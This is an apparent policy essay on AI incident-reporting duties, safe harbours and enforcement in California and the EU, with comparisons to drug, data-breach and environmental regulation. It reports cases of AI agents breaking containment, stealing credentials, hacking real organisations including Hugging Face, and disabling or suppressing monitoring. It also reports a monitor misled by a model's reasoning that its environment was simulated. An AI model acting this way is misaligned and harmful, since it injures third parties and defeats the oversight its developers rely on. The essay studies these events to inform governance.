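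In one incident, Claude extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In all three tests, Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that built the tests had noticed the error.

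Anthropic saw the first signs of the incidents on the day its review began and had identified all three by the next day. It notified the affected organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected the intrusions, so without the review these incidents might well have stayed unknown.

No reporting deadline would have led to earlier disclosure of the incidents, because every deadline in the American and European rules depends on what the developer knows. Even a 24-hour deadline would not have started running in April. The incidents probably fell outside California's definition of a reportable incident, but the same delay could affect one that meets it.

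The July search was also incomplete. In August, assembling transcripts for an independent investigation by METR led Anthropic to records its search had missed, before METR had reported anything. Those records contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the company reported no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

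Pfaff and Sanchirico assume for simplicity that a firm that investigates learns the whole truth. For an AI developer, the quality of the search also matters. Anthropic tested one of its newer monitoring systems on the old incidents and found that it would have missed the malicious package, because Claude's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A developer could search in good faith with such a tool and honestly report finding nothing.

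In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack. No court has tested these allegations. Under a reasonable-belief rule like New York's, the reporting deadline might have started to run if staff saw the signs and dismissed them, but not if they never saw them.

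Legislators could close part of this gap by starting the reporting period when a reasonably diligent developer would have found the incident. They could also require developers to search their logs at fixed intervals. Under either rule, someone outside the company would have to judge whether its search was good enough.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula alone does not easily explain Anthropic's disclosure. The victims the company contacted had noticed nothing, and it probably would not have been fined under any law for staying silent. With p and F both low, a developer weighing only cost would probably have kept quiet.

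One explanation is conscience, since people who discover that their product broke into someone's systems may simply think the victim should know. OpenAI's disclosure may also have given other developers more reason to come forward, because regulators and journalists were likely to ask them whether they had had a similar incident.

A company's staff may also talk, so p depends on how many of them know about the incident. If each of ten people has an independent 1 percent chance of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent, enough to reach the threshold in the worked example. With fifty people it is about 40 percent. Real employees influence one another, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest why a company may find it hard to keep an incident quiet after investigating it thoroughly. The company can lower p by restricting who knows or by discouraging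 people from speaking. California accuses OpenAI of the latter, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

The formula also treats the company as a single person. The manager who decides whether to pass a problem upwards may be the one who caused it, and a report that would benefit the company could end that manager's career.

Finally, a company that discloses first can influence how others understand an incident. Anthropic's July account called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. It also listed ways the incidents differed from OpenAI's. After a longer investigation, Anthropic said it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now attributed the models' behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning that dismissed evidence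 that the targets were real. This incentive can lead companies to report early, but authorities should expect the first account to favour the company.

### Safe harbours and their cost

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal consequence if it meets certain conditions. For self-reporting, this usually means a lower fine, immunity from penalties, or a promise that nobody can use the company's own findings against it in court. All of these reduce r in the formula.

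The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a well-known incentive to self-report, its Audit Policy, in 1995. A firm that finds a violation through a systematic audit can avoid the entire "gravity" component of the fine, which reflects how serious the violation was. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico, the firm must disclose the violation within 10 days of discovery, correct it within 60 days, prevent a recurrence and cooperate with the agency. It must also disclose the violation before the government or a private plaintiff prompts it to. A firm that meets the other conditions but found the violation without a systematic audit gets a 75 percent reduction in the gravity component.

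Many firms wanted more protection, and 21 states had given environmental audits some form of legal privilege by 2000. This means opponents in a lawsuit can't demand the confidential audit documents or use them as evidence, as *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) explains. Some states also offered immunity for violations that firms found and corrected themselves.

Legal protections for firms that self-report have two main drawbacks. Privilege can deprive injured people of the evidence they need to prove their case. Immunity weakens the incentive to prevent violations, because a firm can neglect its precautions, report the violation and pay nothing.

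Guerrero and Innes found evidence of the second cost in data on industries in different US states from 1989 to 2003. Privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution and also reduced government enforcement. More sweeping immunity increased pollution and led to more inspections. States chose these laws for their own reasons, so the comparison can't completely separate the effect of a law from the circumstances that produced it. But the results fit the theory and favour partial protection over full immunity.

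Legislators could not simply copy the Audit Policy for AI, because the EPA excluded repeated violations and any that caused or might cause serious harm. Those exclusions stop firms from gaining leniency for disasters by reporting them, but they would also cover most critical safety incidents. A safe harbour limited to minor matters would encourage developers to report the failures that authorities least need to know about.

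For AI, it might work better for a legislature to waive or sharply reduce the state's penalty for a breach that a developer reports promptly, while leaving victims free to sue. The legislature could also bar the use of the report as an admission but let claimants prove the same facts from logs and testimony. The European Commission's position that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing is a mild version of this.

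Developers in California have reason to worry about how others will use their disclosures. The state is suing OpenAI for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance, and its lawsuit is based partly on what the company itself made public, according to NPR. Other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer, much as other firms could have drawn that lesson from Coors. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Hugging Face had already detected and disclosed the central attack, and because California also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation, which a safe harbour would not normally excuse.

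Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, suggest a reward for reporting that takes nothing from victims. Only developers that contribute safety information, including information about near misses, would receive what others contribute. These developers would get early warning of failures that their own models might repeat. This seems most attractive to companies that expect to learn a lot from their rivals. A developer that believes it is ahead of its rivals may decide that it would give away more than it receives.

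### Measured effects in other industries

Researchers have measured the effects of reporting duties in medicine, data security and environmental protection. None of these fields closely matches AI, but the studies test different parts of the theory.

Medicine shows how much can go unreported when people have little to gain from reporting and little to fear from staying silent. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended "adverse event reporting" for AI, a practice long used in drug safety. In many countries, doctors and other health workers can tell a national authority when they suspect that a drug has harmed a patient. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of reports with an independent estimate of how many reactions had occurred. In the median study, 94 percent of reactions went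 unreported. The median was still 85 percent in the 19 studies of specific serious or severe reactions to particular drugs.

The studies used different methods and counted reactions differently, so the 94 percent rate would not apply everywhere. Most of the reporters were busy clinicians, who often couldn't be sure that the drug had caused the reaction. They usually had much less to lose from a report than a company reporting its own failure. A duty can therefore produce very few reports even when few people have a strong motive to hide anything.

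Like doctors, AI developers can be unsure what caused a problem, and they have a stronger motive to stay silent. But there are only a few of them, so a regulator can ask each one directly, which is impossible with hundreds of thousands of doctors. AI lacks the independent counts that made Hazell and Shakir's comparison possible. The closest substitute comes from California's lawsuit, in which the state says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR, that is more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. The gap suggests that outsiders miss a lot, but it doesn't show how often OpenAI broke the law by not reporting, because the company had no clear duty to report most of these events.

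Data-breach laws offer evidence that a duty to notify can help victims. California was the first US state to require companies to tell people when someone had obtained their personal data, and most other states followed over the next few years. Because the states acted at different times, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared identity theft before and after each law with the trend in states that had not yet adopted one. Using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, the study estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average.

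The effect is modest, and the data have obvious weaknesses. Many victims never complain to the Commission, and many don't know how the thief got their details. A law could also prompt more complaints by making people more aware of identity theft, which would hide some of the law's benefit. The estimate doesn't show how much of the fall came from people protecting themselves after a warning and how much from companies improving their security to avoid having to send one.

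AI incidents share some of these conditions. An organisation that learns an AI agent has stolen its credentials can change them, much as a consumer can watch a bank account. The organisations that Anthropic reached began repairs after it contacted them. But under the state AI laws, reports go to government offices, not to the people affected. For the catastrophes those laws mainly target, a warning to individual victims might come too late to help.

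The Audit Policy is the most direct test of the formula, because firms could choose whether to disclose. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) compared facilities that disclosed violations under the policy with others that could have done so. Facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently experienced inspections or other enforcement measures, and if the agency offered immunity for what they disclosed. Firms thus came forward more often when detection seemed likely and when reporting carried a lower penalty. A later study by the same researchers, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), found that facilities that disclosed violations later improved their compliance, and that regulators shifted inspections away from them, roughly as Kaplow and Shavell recommended.

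These studies can't rule out that the firms that disclosed were already better managed or had already decided to improve. Firms may also have been selective about what they disclosed. Pfaff and Sanchirico warned in 2000 that firms might report small violations to draw attention away from large ones. Their later study, *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that the typical disclosed violation was minor compared with those the EPA uncovered itself. This is probably in part because the policy excluded violations that caused serious harm. Even so, a regulator that relied on disclosures alone would have thought industry's compliance was better than it was.

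AI regulators don't yet have a comparable history of inspections, so developers have less reason to expect that an authority will find what they leave out. They do have reason to fear that victims, employees or researchers will find it, and for now those groups may affect the probability of detection, p, more than regulators do.

Drinking water shows the largest effects of mandatory disclosure. In 1996 the US Congress required water suppliers to give their customers an annual report on water quality, including any violations of health standards. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report to customers, while smaller ones could use less direct methods. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) followed 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003 and compared those that had to mail reports with those that didn't. It estimated that the mailing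 requirement reduced total violations by 30 to 44 percent and the more severe health violations by 40 to 57 percent.

The study covers a single state. Large suppliers differ from small ones in money and expertise as well as reporting duties, so they might have improved more in those years for other reasons, although the researchers tried to account for this statistically. Suppliers also do much of the testing themselves, so the violation records are not fully independent of them.

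Even so, water suppliers were much less able to avoid finding and disclosing problems than AI developers are. Federal rules specified which contaminants to test for, how often, and what level counted as a violation, so suppliers had little option not to test. Customers then received the results at home in a standard form. AI developers choose most of their own tests and set their own thresholds. The closest equivalent is the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers must send to California, but these go to a state office rather than to the public, and there is no common standard for comparing them across companies.

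## What the authorities do with a report, and when none arrives

An AI developer sends its incident report to a government office, whereas water suppliers in Massachusetts had to send their results to the people who drank the water. The effect of an AI incident report therefore depends largely on what officials can do with it. Officials faced their first serious test in the second half of 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The European AI Office questioned both companies, and California's Attorney General sued OpenAI.

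### California's confidential reports

Under SB 53, developers send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's disaster response. The Office must review the reports, but the statute sets no deadline and does not specify what the Office should do if it doubts one. It may pass a report to the Governor, the Legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

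The public can't read the reports because the legislature exempted them from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request state documents. It also exempted the summaries of internal-use risk and reports from developers' employees. There are good reasons to keep these documents private, since a description of how a model got past a company's security could help an attacker, and a developer has less to lose from a report that its customers will never see.

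But confidentiality also makes it hard to tell whether developers are reporting at all. In early October 2026, OpenAI said that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This might count as a critical safety incident if the agents used deception in a way that demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Outsiders can't find out whether OpenAI sent California a report unless the company or the state chooses to tell them. Legislators are in much the same position. At the August hearing that Mission Local covered, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

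From January 1, 2027, the Office must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for employees' reports. Both summaries may contain only anonymised and aggregated information. There are only a handful of large AI developers, compared with hundreds of hospitals or water suppliers, so readers could probably guess which companies were behind two or three incidents. The Office may therefore decide to give little more than a count. A count would still be useful. A zero in the first summary would mean that the Office had reviewed no incident reports from developers, though it would not show whether the developers had applied the law correctly.

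The Office can do little to check what it receives. SB 53 gives it no technical staff and no power to inspect a developer, demand its logs or test its models. Yet someone has to judge partly technical questions, such as what a model's deception implies about the risk of catastrophe. The Attorney General has much stronger powers, but developers don't report to him. Illinois will avoid this split by having developers report to both its emergency agency and its Attorney General.

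### What the European AI Office can demand

The European AI Office gets more detail, because signatories of the Code of Practice must follow their first report with regular updates and a root cause analysis. These reports are confidential too, and the AI Act does not require the Office to publish a yearly summary of them. The public learns about incidents mostly from the companies, officials' speeches and the press.

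The Office also has much more power to ask questions. A law firm's briefing published by Mondaq sets out the steps. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can request the documents and other information it needs to judge whether the developer of a general-purpose model is complying. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, using a programming interface or the source code. It can then require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. A developer that ignores a request, answers misleadingly or obstructs an evaluation can be fined up to the Act's maximum for these developers.

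Mondaq describes powers to inspect premises and interview people, but only for certain AI systems (finished products such as chatbots), not for the models underneath them. This limits what the Office can learn about incidents inside a laboratory. An evaluation under Article 92 could show that a model can break out of a test environment, but not which employees saw the first warning signs or what they did about them. For that, the Office has to rely on documents that the developer selects and sends.

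| | California Office of Emergency Services | California Attorney General | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives developers' incident reports | Yes | Not directly | Yes |
| Can demand documents | No | Yes, by subpoena | Yes, under Article 91 |
| Can question staff | No | Yes, by subpoena | For some AI systems, but apparently not for models |
| Can test the model | No | Not without the company's consent or a court order | Yes, under Article 92 |
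| Can impose changes or penalties | No | Must ask a court | Yes, through the Commission |

The AI Office may not have enough people to use all this. Soares counted 72 staff in its compliance and safety teams, and their work covers far more than incidents. In August the Office also wrote to more than 30 companies about their training data and copyright policies, according to Mondaq. It has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and a scientific panel of independent experts can alert it to dangerous models. But a staff of this size could not read even a small fraction of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched for incidents. The Office would have to trust the company's search or build tools to repeat it.

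Several campaign groups doubt that the Office can check what developers tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The groups, along with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, such as those about computing power and test results.

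If a developer sends no report, the Office can still learn about an incident from others. It has opened an anonymous channel for people who work with developers, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model and suspect its developer of breaking the rules. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) notes that the general complaints tool, which anyone may use, does not cover the duties of model developers. A company attacked by a model it doesn't build on therefore has no dedicated way to complain. It could still write to the Office or disclose the attack publicly, as Hugging Face did.

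### The first European requests

OpenAI and Anthropic privately briefed the Commission in July, before the AI Office's enforcement powers began on August 2. An official quoted in a Reuters report carried by ARY News said the companies would send more information.

The Office sent its first formal requests later that month, on August 24 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or August 29 according to Mondaq. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, because he is a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in these proceedings. The requests went to a range of developers and covered model security, outside evaluation, and monitoring after release. Developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55.

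Lawyers give different accounts of whether companies must answer these requests. Mondaq calls requests for information legally binding. But according to Mätzler, the Office headed the August documents "Simple request for information", and Mondaq says that under the rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request. It is not clear whether the same distinction applies to models. Mondaq says that ignoring a request under the rules for models can lead to a fine. Under either set of rules, a company that gives false information in its answer risks a fine.

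In mid-October, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacking incidents. According to the report, as relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that month that the requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world, and that one topic was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. She did not name the companies. It is unclear from press accounts whether OpenAI and Anthropic received a new request in October or only the one from August.

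A Commission spokesperson later gave more detail about the questions to the two companies, according to Uuk's summary of coverage by the news outlet Rapporteur. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

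The first two of these questions are basic. A developer should already state in its first incident report what happened and who was harmed, yet months after the July briefings the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been and how they had affected Europe. Officials did not consider the briefings enough, which suggests that the voluntary accounts had left large gaps. They may also have wanted formal answers to questions already answered informally, because a company can be fined if a formal answer is wrong.

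The Office's right to ask about the July test could be disputed. Article 91 lets the Commission check whether model developers are meeting their duties, but Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. Questions about the security of models already on sale are much less open to dispute, which may be one reason the first requests were so general.

The Commission had announced no fine or corrective order against either company by the time of the open letter in November. The letter's signatories wanted it to go further by evaluating models and, if necessary, imposing fines and removing models from the market. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system until its provider could prove compliance might hurt a company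 more than a fine.

### California's investigation and lawsuit

In 2025, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, cleared OpenAI's restructuring under a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of reporting by Politico, says he opened a formal investigation in early September and described his office as "engaged with this incident since the start".

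On September 30 he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal order to provide information, as part of a broader inquiry into incidents involving the company and its models. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company looked forward to continuing to work with the office. The state sued the company on November 16.

The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the lawsuit, accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it strictly controlled the tests. It calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". The state claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which in California means a harm affecting a community or a considerable number of people. It also claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair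 or fraudulent business practices.

According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California wants court orders changing OpenAI's conduct, the return of money obtained through unfair competition, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC, and 100 unnamed parties whom the state may identify later.

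The complaint also says that OpenAI's answers to the state's subpoenas amounted to "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts that flattered the company, and a few dozen partly redacted messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents only in general terms. The Vanguard USA quotes this passage from the news site CyberScoop. Bonta's office says OpenAI also did not answer detailed questions about the 80 or more times it had lost control of its agents. Bonta argues that, as a result, nobody knows the full extent of the company's violations.

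OpenAI disputes this account. Pusateri said the company had "undertaken an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its models' behaviour. He said it had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so.

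No court has tested these allegations. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a company can publish a great deal and still refuse to answer a particular question. Seven weeks is also a short time to assemble records of 80 incidents, and some of the redactions may protect other organisations' security. But if the complaint describes the responses accurately, the state learned little from the subpoenas that it could not have read on OpenAI's website.

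### Why the suit rests on general law

The state's announcement does not mention SB 53, and nothing in it or in the press accounts suggests that the complaint pleads a breach of that law. The state is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million. SB 53 could still be part of the state's argument, because the Unfair Competition Law's ban on unlawful practices lets the state rely on violations of other statutes. The Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles the framework breach that SB 53 punishes. But a company's internal policies are not necessarily its published safety framework, and the announcement presents the broken promises mainly as a way of misleading the public.

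Bonta has other reasons to prefer the older laws. The Office of Emergency Services had already said publicly that the Hugging Face attack did not have to be reported, so if he had sued OpenAI for failing to report it, the Attorney General would have had to contradict another part of the state government. He could have avoided that problem by suing over a framework breach, but he would have had to find a specific promise in a document OpenAI had written for itself and prove that the company broke it. The Unfair Competition Law, by contrast, covers misleading statements wherever the company made them.

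The available remedies probably matter even more. SB 53 provides for civil penalties, while public nuisance and unfair competition claims allow a court to order the company to change how it works. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. A court might count differently, for instance by the number of misleading statements, and reach a much larger sum. Still, the state seems to want the court orders, and perhaps the profits, because a state that mainly wanted to punish OpenAI financially would be unlikely to start from $2,500 per violation.

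General law also has a disadvantage, because it does not say how a developer should test a dangerous model. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, and a judge will have to weigh the two with little precedent. OpenAI can reply that its rivals had similar failures and that no rule required better containment. A case that a company broke its own framework would be narrower and, with good evidence, easier to prove, because the company would have set the standard itself.

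California may still enforce SB 53. In September Attorney General Bonta's office said the state was working to hold AI companies accountable under both SB 53 and its existing consumer protection laws. The office had already received a complaint in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation embarrassing because the law requires a company only to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. The office told Fortune (2026) that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", which left open whether it would act on this complaint.

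### Inquiries without an AI reporting law

Authorities can demand information about an AI incident even where no law required the developer to report it. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 3. Alabama's attorney general then turned much of their letter into a compulsory demand, *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, an ordinary consumer law. Six of the subpoena's sixteen requests follow the letter almost word for word, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, and the state also asked for the names of everyone at the company who had raised a safety concern.

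That last request shows how a subpoena differs from an incident report. SB 53 requires a developer to give a short description of what happened, whereas Alabama asked who inside the company had warned about it. The names could lead investigators to witnesses the company would not have offered. But employees could also become more reluctant to raise concerns in writing if they expect their names to reach a prosecutor.

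Federal officials have been less specific in public. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported on September 30 that an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces national consumer-protection law, had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry. Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, but Mission Local reported that they had little success.

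The Canadian province of British Columbia has sued OpenAI, alleging that the company did not report violent activity on ChatGPT by a person who later carried out a mass school shooting, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The case concerns a user's conduct, not the behaviour of a model under test, so it would fall outside the duties described here.

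### What officials learned from the developers

California's case would have been much weaker without OpenAI's own disclosures. The company told the Attorney General's office about the 80 losses of control, and the complaint also relies on OpenAI's public statement about agents disabling their monitors.

But officials could not easily tell what was missing. The figure of 80 came from OpenAI, which ran the search and decided what counted as losing control. IBTimes UK points out that these were not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks, so the number could overstate the danger. It could also understate the danger, because the search may have missed incidents, as Anthropic's first one did. To check the figure, the state would need the logs, or at least a description of how OpenAI had searched them.

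The authorities also had little early information that the public lacked. In August OpenAI said that it would share a technical report with government authorities once its review was complete, and would also publish its findings. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed that the independent investigation that followed would not examine how well the company had handled the warning signs. The available reports therefore covered the attack much better than they covered the basis of California's lawsuit, which alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed those signs.

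To learn more, officials have so far relied on written questions and demands for documents. No authority has announced that it tested one of the models involved or inspected a company's records on site. Bonta and the attorneys general of 24 other jurisdictions seem to consider this inadequate. In their September letter to Congress, they asked for government-led investigations of AI incidents, with a broad mandate, direct access to a company's books and records, and a duty to publish the findings.

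For now, the lawsuit may be California's best way to get that access. If the case goes ahead, the state can use discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence and make witnesses available. OpenAI could object to particular requests, but a judge would decide whether the objections were justified.

This could take years, and much of the evidence might never become public. In 2023 a coalition of states sued Meta, also partly under consumer law, over its social media platforms' effects on children. The trial opened in August 2026, and eight days later the parties announced a proposed settlement, which needs a court's approval. The California Attorney General says it would require Meta to accept an independent auditor with wide access to information and the right to take concerns directly to the states. SB 53 requires no such auditor for AI developers, but California could seek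 similar terms from OpenAI in a settlement.

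## Explaining a breach of the developer's own safety framework

California alleges, among other things, that OpenAI broke its own policies. Such a claim is hard to judge when the company wrote the policy and decides what it means. In February 2026, for example, the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required, and OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework.

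### How a company's own policy becomes binding

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The developer decides what the framework says, so it must arrange outside testing of every new model if it has promised to, but has to do little more than consider outside testing if it has only promised to consider it where appropriate.

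The law excuses a false statement about compliance if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. It has no such exception for failing to comply, so a developer that honestly misreads its own framework could still be liable. But the state would have to persuade a court that the developer's reading was wrong.

It isn't always clear which document is binding. OpenAI's best-known policy is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the safeguards the company will apply as its models become more dangerous. In February, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding in California (*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, 2026). In July, Nolan called the same framework a voluntary commitment (*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026).

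OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which defines loss of control using the same list of crimes as SB 53, from murder to theft, so OpenAI probably wrote it with that law in mind. If this is the company's legal framework, departing from the Preparedness Framework might not breach SB 53, unless the *Frontier Governance Framework* incorporates it. In the February statements that Nolan reported, OpenAI did not raise this defence but argued about what the Preparedness Framework meant.

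### The European framework assessment

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a company that has signed the Code to assess its framework at least every 12 months after putting a model on the market (Measure 1.3). The company must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to the framework, "has been or will be materially undermined". One example of such grounds is a serious incident or near miss, involving its own model or a similar one, that suggests the risks are unacceptable. An incident at one company could therefore oblige its competitors to reassess their frameworks.

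The company must first consider whether the framework suits its models, now and over the next 12 months. It must then list "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence", along with any measures needed to stay compliant. The Code requires a remediation plan only where there is a risk of future breaches, so the company that skipped its biologists' test might not need one if it could show that this was a single lapse.

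That is close to a full duty to explain a breach, but the company writes the explanation mainly for itself. Under Measure 1.4, the AI Office automatically receives the framework and its updates, but apparently not the assessment. Measure 10.1 lets the Office ask how the company made its key decisions about risk, which probably covers the assessment. The public may see a summary of the framework, but nothing in the chapter requires the company to publish its list of breaches.

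Two other documents might expose a breach indirectly. Each update to the framework must come with a changelog, a note of what changed and why, so a company that rewrites a rule after breaking it would have to give some reason for the change. The company must also send the Office a report on each new model, with the test results and the company's justification for going ahead. An official who compared that report with the framework could notice a missing test.

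### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, says this was the first launch OpenAI treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking evaluations.

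The Preparedness Framework has a table listing the capabilities that count as High, the risks they create and the safeguards OpenAI must apply. The dispute turned on the layout of this row, condensed here:

| Capability | Associated risk | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | More cyberattacks, on a larger scale. "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model able to bypass OpenAI's monitoring or isolation could also undermine the company's control of all other risks | Security controls; safeguards against misuse, for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale internal deployment |

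Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Safeguards against misalignment are meant to stop a model that works against its developer, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

The Midas Project argued that the High rating required safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI did not appear to have. OpenAI's account partly supports this. The company had monitored internal use of its coding models for five months, but the monitoring was asynchronous, so it did not intervene while the model was acting. OpenAI acknowledged that this did not prevent harm well enough for a safeguards report, the document in which it is supposed to show that its protections are adequate.

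OpenAI argued that it had not needed these safeguards. It said in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had intended to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred together with long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy, according to proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts.

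Several outside readers rejected this. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, so hers is a critic's account.

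OpenAI's reading has some support. The description of the risk that the misalignment safeguards address includes long-range autonomy, so a reader could take autonomy as a condition for requiring those safeguards. Elsewhere, OpenAI lists a misalignment safeguards report as a potential response to long-range autonomy in a model with High capabilities in any tracked area. That entry would be partly redundant if High cyber capability alone were enough to require the safeguards.

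A reader had also found the text unclear long before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the April 2025 version, said that High cyber capability would "probably" require misalignment safeguards, but that long-range autonomy might turn out to be the crucial trigger.

Still, the critics' reading is better. OpenAI put other conditions, such as "for large-scale internal deployment", in the safeguards column and could have put the autonomy condition there too. The LessWrong post supports the claim that the text was unclear, but it gives the critics' reading as its best guess.

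The claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy was also uncertain. OpenAI said it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of computer tasks. The system card reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, tested the model and saw it produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. This is some evidence that the model could sustain long tasks, though it falls short of an unaided cyberattack.

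OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about cybersecurity. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it treated the lack of evidence on autonomy as a reason not to require the safeguards. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the framework.

The two readings may have differed less in practice than the argument suggests. According to the LessWrong post, the framework lets OpenAI show that a model is safe from misalignment by establishing that it lacks autonomous capability. So even on the critics' reading, OpenAI might have complied by writing a report arguing that the model lacked this capability. But it would have had to present and defend its evidence, which is harder than saying that no report was due.

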